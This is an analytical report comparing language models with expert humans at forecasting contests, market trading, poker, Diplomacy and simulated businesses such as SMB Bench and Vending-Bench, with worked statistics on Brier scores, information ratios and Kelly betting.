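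Language models have their own biases. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, an open model, for seven forecasts on each of 293 Metaculus questions and took the median. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower scores are better. Taking the median improved the score only from 0.247 to 0.239, while training the model on the outcomes of other events improved it to 0.179. So most of the removable error was not random variation between the model's answers. The untrained model was also a poor forecaster, since answering 50% to every question would score 0.25.

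### Many small decisions

A model might also beat the best human without being better at any single decision. A 1989 rule by Grinold, which Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, explains and revises, shows how:

information ratio ≈ skill per decision × √number of independent decisions

The information ratio is like the Sharpe ratio, but it measures return and risk relative to a benchmark such as a share index. Skill is the correlation between forecasts and actual returns, so 0 means no skill and 1 means perfect foresight.

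Suppose a model has a skill of only 0.02 but makes 2,500 independent decisions a year. Its information ratio is 0.02 × 50 = 1.0. An excellent investor with a skill of 0.10 who makes 50 decisions a year has a ratio of 0.10 × 7.1 = 0.7. On simple bets that win or lose the same amount, the model is right 51% of the time and the investor 55%, yet the model has the better record. The investor would need to make 100 decisions a year with the same skill to match the model.

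Scale may be the strongest reason to expect language models to win at trading. An analyst can follow a limited number of companies closely, while a firm can run thousands of copies of a model and have each study a different company. The Medallion fund already uses scale in a similar way, by making a huge number of trades with a tiny edge, but it relies on specialised algorithms. Language models could extend the method to decisions that require reading.

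The main objection is that correlated decisions do not count as independent. If every pair of the model's 2,500 bets has a correlation of just 0.01, they diversify risk no better than 96 independent bets, and the model's information ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.2. The investor's ratio falls only from 0.7 to 0.6 at the same correlation, so hers is now much higher. More bets would barely help the model, because at that correlation no number of bets diversifies risk better than 100 independent ones.

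Menchero notes that many practitioners make this mistake by counting every share they hold as a separate bet, so the information ratios they expect are too high. He also cites Ding and Martin, who showed that when skill varies from one period to the next, the information ratio cannot exceed average skill divided by the standard deviation of skill, however many assets a trader adds. Language models are especially exposed to this problem because copies of one model share the same errors. If the model wrongly predicts that interest rates will fall, that error may affect its forecasts for a thousand companies on the same morning.

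Restrictions on trading lower the ratio further. A fund that cannot bet on falling prices, for example, cannot use half of a good forecaster's predictions. CFA Institute's *Analysis of Active Portfolio Management* (2025) lists two other limitations of the rule: nobody knows their skill in advance, and independent decisions are hard to define. The calculation shows how a model could win with modest skill, but a developer who counts every trade as an independent decision will get far too optimistic an answer.

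### Learning from context

A model can adapt to change without further training if the harness puts new information in its prompt. This is the fastest way to adapt, and it works well when the new facts are clear, such as a change in a company's dividend. Adapting is harder when the model has to work out from its own results that something has changed.

SMB Bench tests this harder case. The model starts a new conversation each morning with access to the business's records and the notes it has written to itself. In some versions, customers who receive less than they ordered gradually reduce their future orders. The model can prevent this by paying for emergency supplies, but it has to discover the pattern first.

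In one run, Gemini 4 Argon protected two of its six customers on the second day. On the tenth morning, it compared them with the other four, whose orders had roughly halved, and protected those four too. Models rarely adapted this well. Across 323 simulated quarters with such customers, nine leading models from 2026 noted the link between protection and orders in writing in 69 quarters. In only 12 of those did they also protect all six customers within three days of writing it down.

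The models often failed to act on their own conclusions. In 107 of the 136 cases where a model wrote down a demand forecast, it stocked less than 60% of that amount. Bansal and colleagues replayed some of the quarters in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol had noted a need for more stock, and placed orders to match the notes. This raised the value of the business by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales. Such failures are probably easier to fix than a lack of understanding, since a harness could remind the model of its notes or carry them out automatically.

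### Retraining on real outcomes

Developers can instead change the model itself. They can retrain it on newer text to update its knowledge of the world, or use reinforcement learning to reward good results. Turtel and colleagues used reinforcement learning in *Future-as-Label*. Their model made four forecasts for each event using only news from before a cutoff date. Training then scored each forecast against what happened and reinforced those that scored better than the average of the four. The events were already over, so this shows that models can learn from outcomes, but not that they can keep up with a changing world.

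Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, came closer to continuous learning. Each evening their system collects questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be between 84 and 85°F. A model searches the web and gives a probability for each. The following evening the system looks up the answers, calculates rewards and updates the model. Three open models improved over successive days of training. But they may just have been getting better at forecasting in general, which would have helped even if the world hadn't changed. To test whether they were adapting, researchers would have to compare them with models whose training stopped shortly before a major change.

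Outcomes are a poor training signal because they are partly luck. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best forecast is 70%. But 30% of the time the event doesn't happen, and a forecast of 40% scores better. Training then pushes the model in the wrong direction, and only a large number of events will correct this.

Earlier experiments show that training can make a forecasting model overconfident or incoherent. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a model on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. With a standard training method, 39% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. The method rescaled the rewards for each question, which weakened the penalty for being confidently wrong. Removing the rescaling fixed most of the overconfidence, but some answers turned into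 gibberish or mixed English with Chinese. Penalizing these answers made the training more stable. The final model was more accurate than OpenAI's o1, a leading model from 2024, but less accurate than the market prices.

The researchers also showed the model each question only once, because training on the same past events again taught it the answers rather than how to forecast. The supply of useful data is therefore much smaller than it looks.

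Delayed results also make training harder, because when a business loses money over 90 days, it is difficult to tell which of several thousand decisions caused the loss. Bansal and colleagues addressed this by restarting their simulation from a morning late in the quarter and having Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, continue from there four times. They rewarded the attempts that made more profit than the original run. Every attempt faced the same random events, so differences in profit came from the model's decisions.

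The training made the model steadier. On a business it had not seen before, it withdrew protection from customers once per quarter on average, compared with 5.8 times before training. Its profit improved by $1,489 a quarter, but the standard error was $1,133, so the improvement could easily be luck, and the model still lost $4,495 a quarter. An earlier Qwen model trained to copy successful runs did much worse, breaking down in 17 of 24 tests and never beating the run it was continuing. Cunningham similarly warns that an imitator that departs slightly from what the expert did can end up in a situation the expert's records don't cover.

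Outside a simulation, traders and distributors have to learn from whatever happens, so their success at adapting depends on whether feedback arrives faster than conditions change. If conditions last two years, a model that learns from quarterly results gets eight rounds of feedback, while one that learns from daily clicks gets about 730. A model is therefore much more likely to adapt through retraining when it chooses headlines than when it invests for the long term. People get equally little feedback on long-term investments, so the model won't necessarily do worse than they do, but its capacity for practice may not give it an advantage.

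### How rivals might respond

A model could keep its advantage if its developer improves it faster than competitors can respond. Kotthoff recalls reading that the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo thought he had found its weakness, not realising that AlphaGo's developers could retrain it overnight. But rival firms can also retrain their models overnight. Kotthoff imagines competing trading systems, driven by language models, that constantly alter themselves in response to each other, which could leave all of them with little profit.

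Language models could outperform the best human traders even if the models' profits were low. If competition between models left every model earning the market return, and the best human trader earned less, the models would still have outperformed her. To keep up, human traders would have to close that gap, most likely by using the same models.

### If a language model builds the trader

Even if machines outperform the best humans at these tasks, those machines may not be language models. The rival view is that specialised numerical models will keep doing the trading and ranking, while language models build and supervise them. Kotthoff says he wouldn't trust a machine learning system with his own portfolio, but he expects people to increasingly use language models to write the code for entire trading systems.

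The results from SMB Bench support the first half of this view. Bansal and colleagues compared 16 leading language models with a fixed buying rule that estimates demand from the past 14 days of sales, then buys enough from the cheapest supplier to cover it plus a small reserve. The rule earned $6,412 a quarter on average. Only three models earned more, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, earned $7,749. A longer hand-written program based on the practices of real wholesalers earned $10,795. A language model in charge of this business might earn the most by writing such a program and letting it run.

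But the fixed rule earned $10,051 in normal quarters and only $4,592 when customers reacted to shortages or a supplier became unreliable. The rule can't change itself, so somebody has to notice that conditions have changed and rewrite it. A general model's wide knowledge should be most useful for this kind of work.

A firm could also train a language model for its own market, rather than choose between a general language model and a numerical one. After its training on outcomes, Qwen3-32B forecast better than Qwen3-235B, a general model from the same family with seven times as many parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

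A language model that builds and supervises a trading program would fulfil the forecast only if it makes the important decisions. People at Renaissance get the credit for Medallion's results because they designed its programs. By the same standard, a language model should get the credit if it chooses the strategies, writes and tests the programs, decides how much money to commit and switches the programs off when the market changes. If it only writes code to a person's specification, and that person decides what to run and when to stop, the credit should go to the person using AI. A contest between a model and a human team should therefore let each side build and manage its own trading system.

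## Forecasting events: models against expert forecasters and market prices

A forecaster only has to estimate how likely an event is. Unlike the fund manager, she doesn't have to choose the size and timing of a trade, and her answer doesn't move the price. Forecasting contests therefore test judgement under uncertainty but not execution. They are mostly relevant to the second premise, that models will judge better than the best person, but also to the first, because entrants usually have to find their own information.

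Many contests use the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a forecaster's probabilities, so lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance to a rise in interest rates and a 30% chance to a company listing its shares by June. If rates rise but the company doesn't list, her squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, and her Brier score is 0.065. Another forecaster who said 95% and 60% has squared errors of 0.0025 and 0.36, which give him a worse score of 0.18. Scores on different sets of questions aren't directly comparable, since some questions are much easier than others.

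### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

ForecastBench automatically generates sets of 1,000 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have memorised the answers. Some are "dataset" questions, which ask how a number such as a share price will change. The others are "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and often concern one-off events. Superforecasters clearly beat the best language model in the original comparison, which used 200 of the questions.

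By October 2025 the gap had narrowed. GPT-4.5, the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's sample, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the superforecasters. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year. At that rate, they would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

In July 2026 the institute announced that several systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It trailed the superforecasters, but a system exactly as accurate as they are would trail by at least as much about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't establish either that the superforecasters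 are better or that the systems are equally good.

The leaderboard now uses a difficulty-adjusted Brier Index. Epoch AI explains that perfect forecasts score 100% on this index and uninformed guesses score 50%. Lightning Rod AI, a company that builds forecasting models, reported that the superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall in July, with 69.3%.

How AI systems compare with superforecasters depends on the type of question. In April, superforecasters led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). By July, Cassi's system had moved ahead of them. On dataset questions, the Forecasting Research Institute counted 17 AI submissions ahead of the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard. Dataset questions suit software because much of the work is looking up past figures and calculating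 how often something has happened.

The main objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* is that the superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024. The institute therefore has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it admits that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but its objection is sound. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

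A participant quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also objects that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance. Chance could explain one success more easily than 17, though systems that use similar models and answer the same questions tend to succeed or fail together.

The comparison is also biased in the superforecasters' favour, because it set a single model against the median of a group of people, and taking a median removes much of the noise in individual forecasts. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier announcement noted this.

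### Metaculus's professional forecasters

Metaculus has people and AI systems answer the same new questions, so the comparison doesn't rely on old human forecasts. Its tournament series, FutureEval, compares a team of ten professional forecasters ("Pros") with a team of the ten best bots, which are language models running in software built for forecasting. Metaculus chooses the Pros for their excellent records on its site and their clear explanations.

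In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus also gave 99 of these questions to the Pros. It chose the bot team by performance on the other 198, so bots could not get onto the team through lucky answers to the 99 used to compare them with the Pros. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots had the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

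The score for each yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the Pros gave it 60% and the bots gave it 49%, the bots score about −20. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval | Best model with Metaculus's standard prompt, and its rank among all bots |
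|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | GPT-4o, 4th |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 | o1-preview, 6th |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | o1, 1st |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | o3, 2nd |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | GPT-5.1, 18th |

The bots showed no clear progress against the Pros for four tournaments, then nearly caught up. Better models probably explain part of the change, since the leading developers who answered a survey all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model. Better harnesses also seem to have helped. Until 2025, a new model with just a simple prompt could rank among the top bots, but by spring 2026 the best bot of this kind finished only 18th.

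The newest results, which Wilson (2026) published in December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, are closer still. The bot team scored −0.26 with a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way, so either the Pros or the bots could still be better by a meaningful amount. The improvement since spring was also too small to distinguish from chance.

The forecast is about the best individual, and the best human forecasters have kept a slight lead over the best bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. In summer, only four did. Metaculus warns that luck affects these individual rankings more than it affects the team comparison. The best Pro in spring averaged 25.3 points and the best bot 20.5, but each figure had a margin of error of about six points.

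Adding weaker bots made the AI team worse. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1. Weak bots may share errors, which averaging can't remove.

In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that models would pass its Pros by mid-2027. The projection covers models using Metaculus's standard prompt, so it doesn't conflict with the near tie between the Pros and the best bots in 2026. The Pros also use language models for research, so they may improve too, and they are closer to "the best human using AI" than to people working alone.

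### The AI victory in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest, open to anyone. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Entrants made predictions on questions such as what the price of Brent crude oil would be and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres.

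Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours and spent a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. He finished ahead of four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

The victory continued a fast rise in the bots' rankings. The best bot in the Cup came 25th in June 2025 and eighth that September. In the spring 2026 Cup, a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with Preseen. This series of improving results is more convincing than a single win, which could be luck.

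But the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Many of the hundreds of people who enter each Cup are amateurs who answer only a few questions. In spring 2026, only 54 of 1,130 people forecast on more than three quarters of the questions. The rules also reward forecasters who are closest to the truth for longest, so it helps to answer early and keep forecasts up to date. That gives an advantage to a bot that can check the news at any hour, while a person with a job may score lower without having worse judgement. *Telling the Future* compares such results to exhibition matches.

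### Ranking ventures on Kickstarter

*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, used a Kickstarter tournament to test how well models and people predict what the public will pay for, a judgement closer to an editor's. The models compared 30 ventures two at a time while they were still raising money. The researchers combined the answers into a ranking and compared it with how much each venture raised. The human forecasters were 346 experienced managers recruited online and three investors with MBAs.

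A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking, and 0 means no relation. People's rankings had correlations between 0.04 and 0.45 with the real results. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, reached 0.74 and ordered almost four in five pairs correctly.

This is a large lead, but 30 ventures leave much uncertainty. A 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.74 runs from about 0.5 to 0.9, and the researchers could only identify Gemini as the best model after seeing the results. The tournament provides good evidence that models can beat experienced managers at this task, but much less evidence about how they compare with the best venture investors, who also meet the founders and can question them.

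### Earlier claims that models were superhuman

In September 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety claimed that their bot was a superhuman forecaster. They had tested it on 177 Metaculus questions whose answers were already known, and let it search only for older articles. Its Brier score was 0.0934, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952.

Critics objected that the lead depended on a statistical adjustment of the bot's probabilities, without which its score was 0.0999. The researchers had not also adjusted the crowd's forecasts. Danny Halawi, another forecasting researcher, found that the result did not hold on a different set of questions. The bot may also have had access to some of the answers. Search engines sometimes give an article the wrong date, and the model's training data may have included events after its supposed cutoff.

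Bridgewater's researchers were more careful in testing their own system, the AIA Forecaster. On two ForecastBench rounds that had already ended, it scored 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. They found that 1.65% of its search results contained information from after the forecast date. Even that small share could matter, because the lead was also small and a single article that reveals the answer can turn a poor forecast into a perfect one. They also tested the system on 64 live markets in August 2025, too few to show whether it was more or less accurate than the market price.

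These disputes don't show that the systems were bad, and the 2026 results suggest that the claims were early rather than absurd.

### Can models beat the market price?

A trader has to beat the market price, which may be harder than matching a superforecaster. ForecastBench gives entrants the current price with each market question, so anyone could copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the leaderboard in August, compared the entrants with this strategy. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by then. Among those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

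Matching superforecasters on these questions therefore does not show that a model could make money. The correction is strict enough that a small real advantage could fail to pass it. But if most entrants would have scored better by copying the market price, their research and reasoning made their forecasts worse.

A model that is less accurate than the market can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the price typically misses the true probability by 10 percentage points and a model misses it by 12. If their errors are independent, the average of the two misses by only 7.8 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average misses by about 10.1 points, so the model adds nothing. Bridgewater's researchers found that their forecaster was less accurate than prices on heavily traded prediction markets, but that combining its forecasts with the prices gave more accurate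 predictions than the prices alone.

This result supports the view that language models' forecasts contain some information that market prices don't reflect. It also suggests that these forecasts should take the market price into account as evidence and differ from it only when there is a good reason.

### Accuracy and profit

Suppose a prediction-market contract costs $0.60 and pays $1 if an event happens. A trader correctly believes that the probability is 0.63. Her expected gain per contract, before fees, is

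0.63 × $0.40 − 0.37 × $0.60 = $0.03

The Kelly formula gives the share of her capital that she should bet to make it grow as fast as possible in the long run:

(probability − price) ÷ (1 − price) = 0.03 ÷ 0.40 = 7.5%

With $10,000, she would spend $750 on 1,250 contracts and expect to gain $37.50. A fee of two cents per contract would reduce the expected gain by two thirds.

If her estimate is three percentage points too high, the true probability is 0.60, so her expected gain is zero and she should bet nothing. If she keeps betting 7.5% of her capital on such contracts, she will break even on average, but her capital will tend to shrink by about 0.2% per bet because recovering from a loss takes a larger percentage gain. If the true probability is 0.57, she loses three cents per contract on average.

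An advantage of this size barely changes a forecasting score. When the true probability is 0.63, a forecast of 0.63 has an expected Brier score only 0.0009 better than a forecast of 0.60. The expected t-statistic of that difference would reach 2 only after about 4,100 independent questions. The 99 questions that Metaculus gave its Pros are enough to reveal a large gap in skill, but too few to reveal an edge this small, which could still support a trading business.

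A forecaster can also be less accurate than the market overall and still make money. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues estimated from a simulation that their model would have returned more than 10% on its Polymarket bets, though its forecasts were less accurate than the market prices. This is possible if the model chooses its bets well, since it can skip contracts on which it has no advantage. But a simulation on past questions doesn't show whether other traders would have sold enough contracts at those prices.

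Hindustan Times reported two cases of real profits on Kalshi, a prediction market. The forecasting company FutureSearch had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the price. One of Preseen's developers had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The first gain is small and covers only about three months. The second is too large to dismiss easily, but the top Kalshi traders will include people who were lucky as well as skilled.

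Models also have to turn their forecasts into sensible bets. Stair AI (2026) ran a contest in which 56 AI agents bet on World Cup matches through Polymarket. It reports that 68% of the agents would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own probabilities. Stair AI sells tools for auditing agents, so it benefits from finding such mistakes. It also reports that 24% of bets went against the outcome that the agent's reasoning most supported. These bets were not necessarily wrong, because betting on a team with only a 30% chance of winning is sensible if the market price implies 20%.

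### From single forecasts to continuous decisions

FutureEval's bots can answer each question once, because the summer tournament doesn't require them to update their forecasts (Metaculus, 2026). A trader has to keep revising her estimate and decide each time whether the change justifies the cost of another trade. The Cup is closer to trading, since it rewards forecasters who stay accurate as news arrives. But its entrants have no capital to lose, and one forecast doesn't limit what they can do next. LiveTradeBench adds both constraints by having models trade prediction-market contracts and other assets.

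Traders and editors also need conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if someone takes a certain action. For example, an editor may want to know how many subscribers will renew if he puts a programme at the top of the page. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement, and thought models were still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

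Even an accurate conditional forecast may not be enough for the editor to decide what to do. Programmes at the top of the page may have high renewal rates because editors put their best programmes there, so moving a weak programme to the top won't necessarily help. A video service can find out with an A/B test. The institute is studying such questions with Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point after changing one decision.

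The models' speed and low cost matter more in continuous work than in a tournament. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, a firm could have a model update thousands of forecasts every day, which would give it the advantage of scale described earlier.

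Fantasy football, in which players manage an imaginary team and score points based on how real footballers perform, gives some early evidence on repeated decisions. Reuters' *Fantasy football's AI managers close the gap* (2026) analysed seven English Premier League fantasy teams that followed chatbots' instructions. After eight rounds of the 2026–27 season, they averaged 499 points, close to the average human's 502 but about 75 points below the top 1,000 players.

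The chatbots made about as few transfers as the best managers, so they did not trade too much. They fell behind on their choice of captain, whose points count double, and left more points on the bench than the typical manager. A former champion told Reuters that models have most trouble predicting how many minutes each footballer will play, which depends on injuries and the real coach's decisions. Luck probably accounts for some of the top players' lead, since they are the best of millions and eight rounds is a short period. Even so, the chatbots only matched the average player, which leaves them much further from the best humans than the specialised bots in Metaculus's tournaments are.

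## Hidden information and opponents: poker, negotiation and simulated businesses

Opponents in a game, a negotiation or a market hide what they know, bluff, and exploit anyone whose behaviour they can predict. This makes competing against them different from forecasting how many cars Tesla will deliver, where the forecast doesn't change the result.

Opponents can also change what the evidence means. A poker player can use the belief-updating rule given earlier to estimate what cards her opponent holds, but she needs to know how often he bets with strong cards and with weak ones. He can change those frequencies at any time, and he has good reason to if he thinks she has worked them out.

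### How often to bluff

Suppose two players reach the end of a hand with $100 in the pot, and she bets another $100. He can fold, which costs him nothing more, or call by paying $100 to see her cards. Calling wins him $200 if she is bluffing, since he takes the pot and her bet, and loses him $100 if she isn't. If a share *q* of her bets are bluffs, his average gain from calling is

*q* × $200 − (1 − *q*) × $100

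This is zero when *q* is one third. He should always call if she bluffs more often than that, and always fold if she bluffs less often. At one third, calling and folding do equally well, so he can't exploit how often she bluffs.

Bluffing at this rate is also profitable. Suppose she is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing hand, and only she knows which. If nobody bet, she would win the $100 half the time, an average of $50. If she bets all her winning hands and half her losing ones, a third of her bets are bluffs, and she averages $75 whether he calls or folds. He can hold her average to $50 by folding to every bet if she never bluffs, or by calling every bet if she bets every hand.

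A balanced strategy like this is safe, but it isn't always the most profitable. Suppose he calls 70% of her bets, when he should call only half. She still averages $75 with the balanced strategy, but she could average $85 by never bluffing. If he noticed and started folding, though, her average would fall to $50.

Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium when neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy and plays each seat equally often cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does.

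### Libratus and Pluribus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built Libratus to play two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player has two private cards, up to five shared cards lie face up on the table, and players can bet any amount up to all their chips. The full game is too large to solve exactly, so Libratus first learned a simplified version by playing against itself.

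During practice, the program calculated how much more each alternative action would have won and kept a running total for each, called its regret. It then chose actions in proportion to their positive regret. If the totals were 30 for raising, 10 for calling and −20 for folding, it would next raise 75% of the time and call 25%. With enough practice, the average strategy produced by this method (counterfactual regret minimisation) approaches an equilibrium of the simplified game. During a match, Libratus also searched for a more precise strategy from the current position onwards. Overnight, it worked out responses to bet sizes its opponents had used that were missing from the simplified game.

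In January 2017 Libratus beat four leading professionals by 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100) over 120,000 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) put the computation behind Libratus at more than 15 million core-hours, or about 1,700 years on a single processor core.

Brown and Sandholm's next program, Pluribus, played six-player poker. An equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees against losing when there are more than two players, so there was less theoretical reason to expect Pluribus to succeed. It trained by playing against itself for eight days on one 64-core server. During play, it searched a few moves ahead and allowed for several ways its opponents might continue.

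In 2019 the poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker, according to Carnegie Mellon University. It won by an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 2.5, so the t-statistic was about 1.9 even after an adjustment for luck. Two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus and also lost.

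Pluribus beat professional poker players without adapting to them, although they could adapt to its play. Brown and Sandholm explain in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that a player who abandons equilibrium to exploit an opponent becomes exploitable too. They add that, except in small games, existing methods for learning an opponent's habits needed too many hands to compete with humans.

So hidden information alone doesn't stop programs from beating human experts. A program doesn't have to work out what its opponents are thinking if it makes few mistakes and reveals nothing they can exploit. But Libratus and Pluribus are specialised algorithms that use no language, and they would have to train again if the rules of poker changed.

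### Cicero's division of labour

Diplomacy depends much more on language. Seven players each control a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private, and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Promises are not binding, so players have to judge who will keep them.

Meta's Cicero (2022) combined a language model with a planning system. The planner predicted each player's moves from the board and the conversation so far, and used those predictions to choose Cicero's moves. The language model wrote messages consistent with those moves, and filters removed any that were nonsensical or revealed too much. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of participants who played more than once.

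Li and colleagues call this human-level play, which is fair because a player in the top 10% of a league can still be some way below its best player. Cicero is closer to the forecast than the poker programs because it had to use language to win people's cooperation. But a separate algorithm trained for Diplomacy chose the moves, so Cicero's success doesn't show that a language model could have planned the game alone.

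### Language models at the poker table

General language models have learned from a great deal of writing about poker, but they still lose to specialised programs. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 two-player hands against a program that their company offers to people studying the game. The program approximates equilibrium play and had previously beaten Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker championship, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. The models received a written description of each hand and had no calculator or other tools.

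GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100). The newer GPT-5.4 lost 17.8 bb/100, but the difference is small enough to be luck. Models have improved quickly since GPT-4, from 2023, which lost 136 bb/100, about twice as much as an agent that folded whenever it could.

No human played in this test. Provost and colleagues note that strong professionals win about 5 bb/100 against other people, but they might well lose to this program. The professionals who played Libratus, a different program, lost 14.7 bb/100, nearly as much as GPT-5.3 lost here. We can't tell from these figures how GPT-5.3 would do against a professional.

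Some of the models' errors are basic. GPT-5.3 misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. Claude Opus 4.6 once held three fours and described its hand as a king and a queen with no pair.

GPT-5.3 was also too predictable. When its opponent raised before any shared cards appeared, it raised again only with its best hands and called with almost all the others. It bluffed too little, so an observant opponent would know when to fold. The company's program does not adjust to individual players, so it could not take full advantage of this. A strong human might win more from GPT-5.3 than the program did.

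A better harness reduces these losses considerably. For *PokerSkill*, experienced players on the research team wrote advice covering about 60 betting situations and 23 types of hand. Their software identifies the current situation, shows the model only the relevant advice, and restricts it to reasonable actions. Each version played at least 5,000 hands against the same program as in the GTO Wizard test.

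| Player | Result with an ordinary prompt (bb/100) | Result with the expert rules (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 | −5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | −8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 | −8.7 |
| The rules with no language model | – | −13.2 |

GPT-5.5 with the rules did much better than either GPT-5.5 or the rules alone, so the model's judgement helped. The combination still lost by more than twice the standard error of 2.1, and people supplied much of the strategy. This is better evidence for combining language models with human expertise than for replacing the experts.

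Models also fail to act on their own reasoning when they play poker, as they did in SMB Bench. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* reports this "knowing–doing" gap and finds that language models cannot compete with traditional poker algorithms.

In other contests, language models play only each other. Vals AI's *Poker Agent* seats 17 models at ten-player tables for 20,000 hands, and Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a tournament of two-player games between leading models. These contests can rank the models, but the winner may play poorly by human standards.

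Nate Silver, who has played poker professionally, asked OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, to simulate a hand and reported in *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker* that it got almost everything wrong. The same model then won PokerBattle.ai, a tournament for nine language models. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* reports that most of the models played well but struggled with bluffing, position and basic maths.

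Even the ranking in that tournament is uncertain. According to SweetSoftPillow's summary, *AI Poker Tournament Results*, each model played 3,799 hands, and o3 turned $100,000 into $136,691. Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished about $3,000 behind, a gap that one or two large pots could explain.

Instead of playing poker directly, a language model could write a program that plays, just as it could build a trading system. In *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues gave models five rounds to write and refine such programs, then entered the programs in six-player tournaments. Claude 4 Sonnet's programs came first. They played only against other models' programs, so the result doesn't show whether a language model could write one as strong as Libratus.

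### Running a vending machine for a year

In simulated businesses, a model has to manage stock and cash and plan for the long term, as well as deal with opponents. The best-known series of these simulations comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. Its *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and scores it on its bank balance after a simulated year. The model finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. It pays $2 a day for the location, and the run ends early if it misses this payment for more than ten days in a row.

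The model can see its emails, stock and bank balance, but not how demand responds to price, season and weather, the lowest price a supplier would accept, or which suppliers are dishonest or about to go out of business. Customers may demand refunds at any time. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the model has to remember what it agreed to months earlier.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and undercut each other's prices, but each is scored only on its own balance. The table combines the leaderboard with Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026).

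| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance in the September Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
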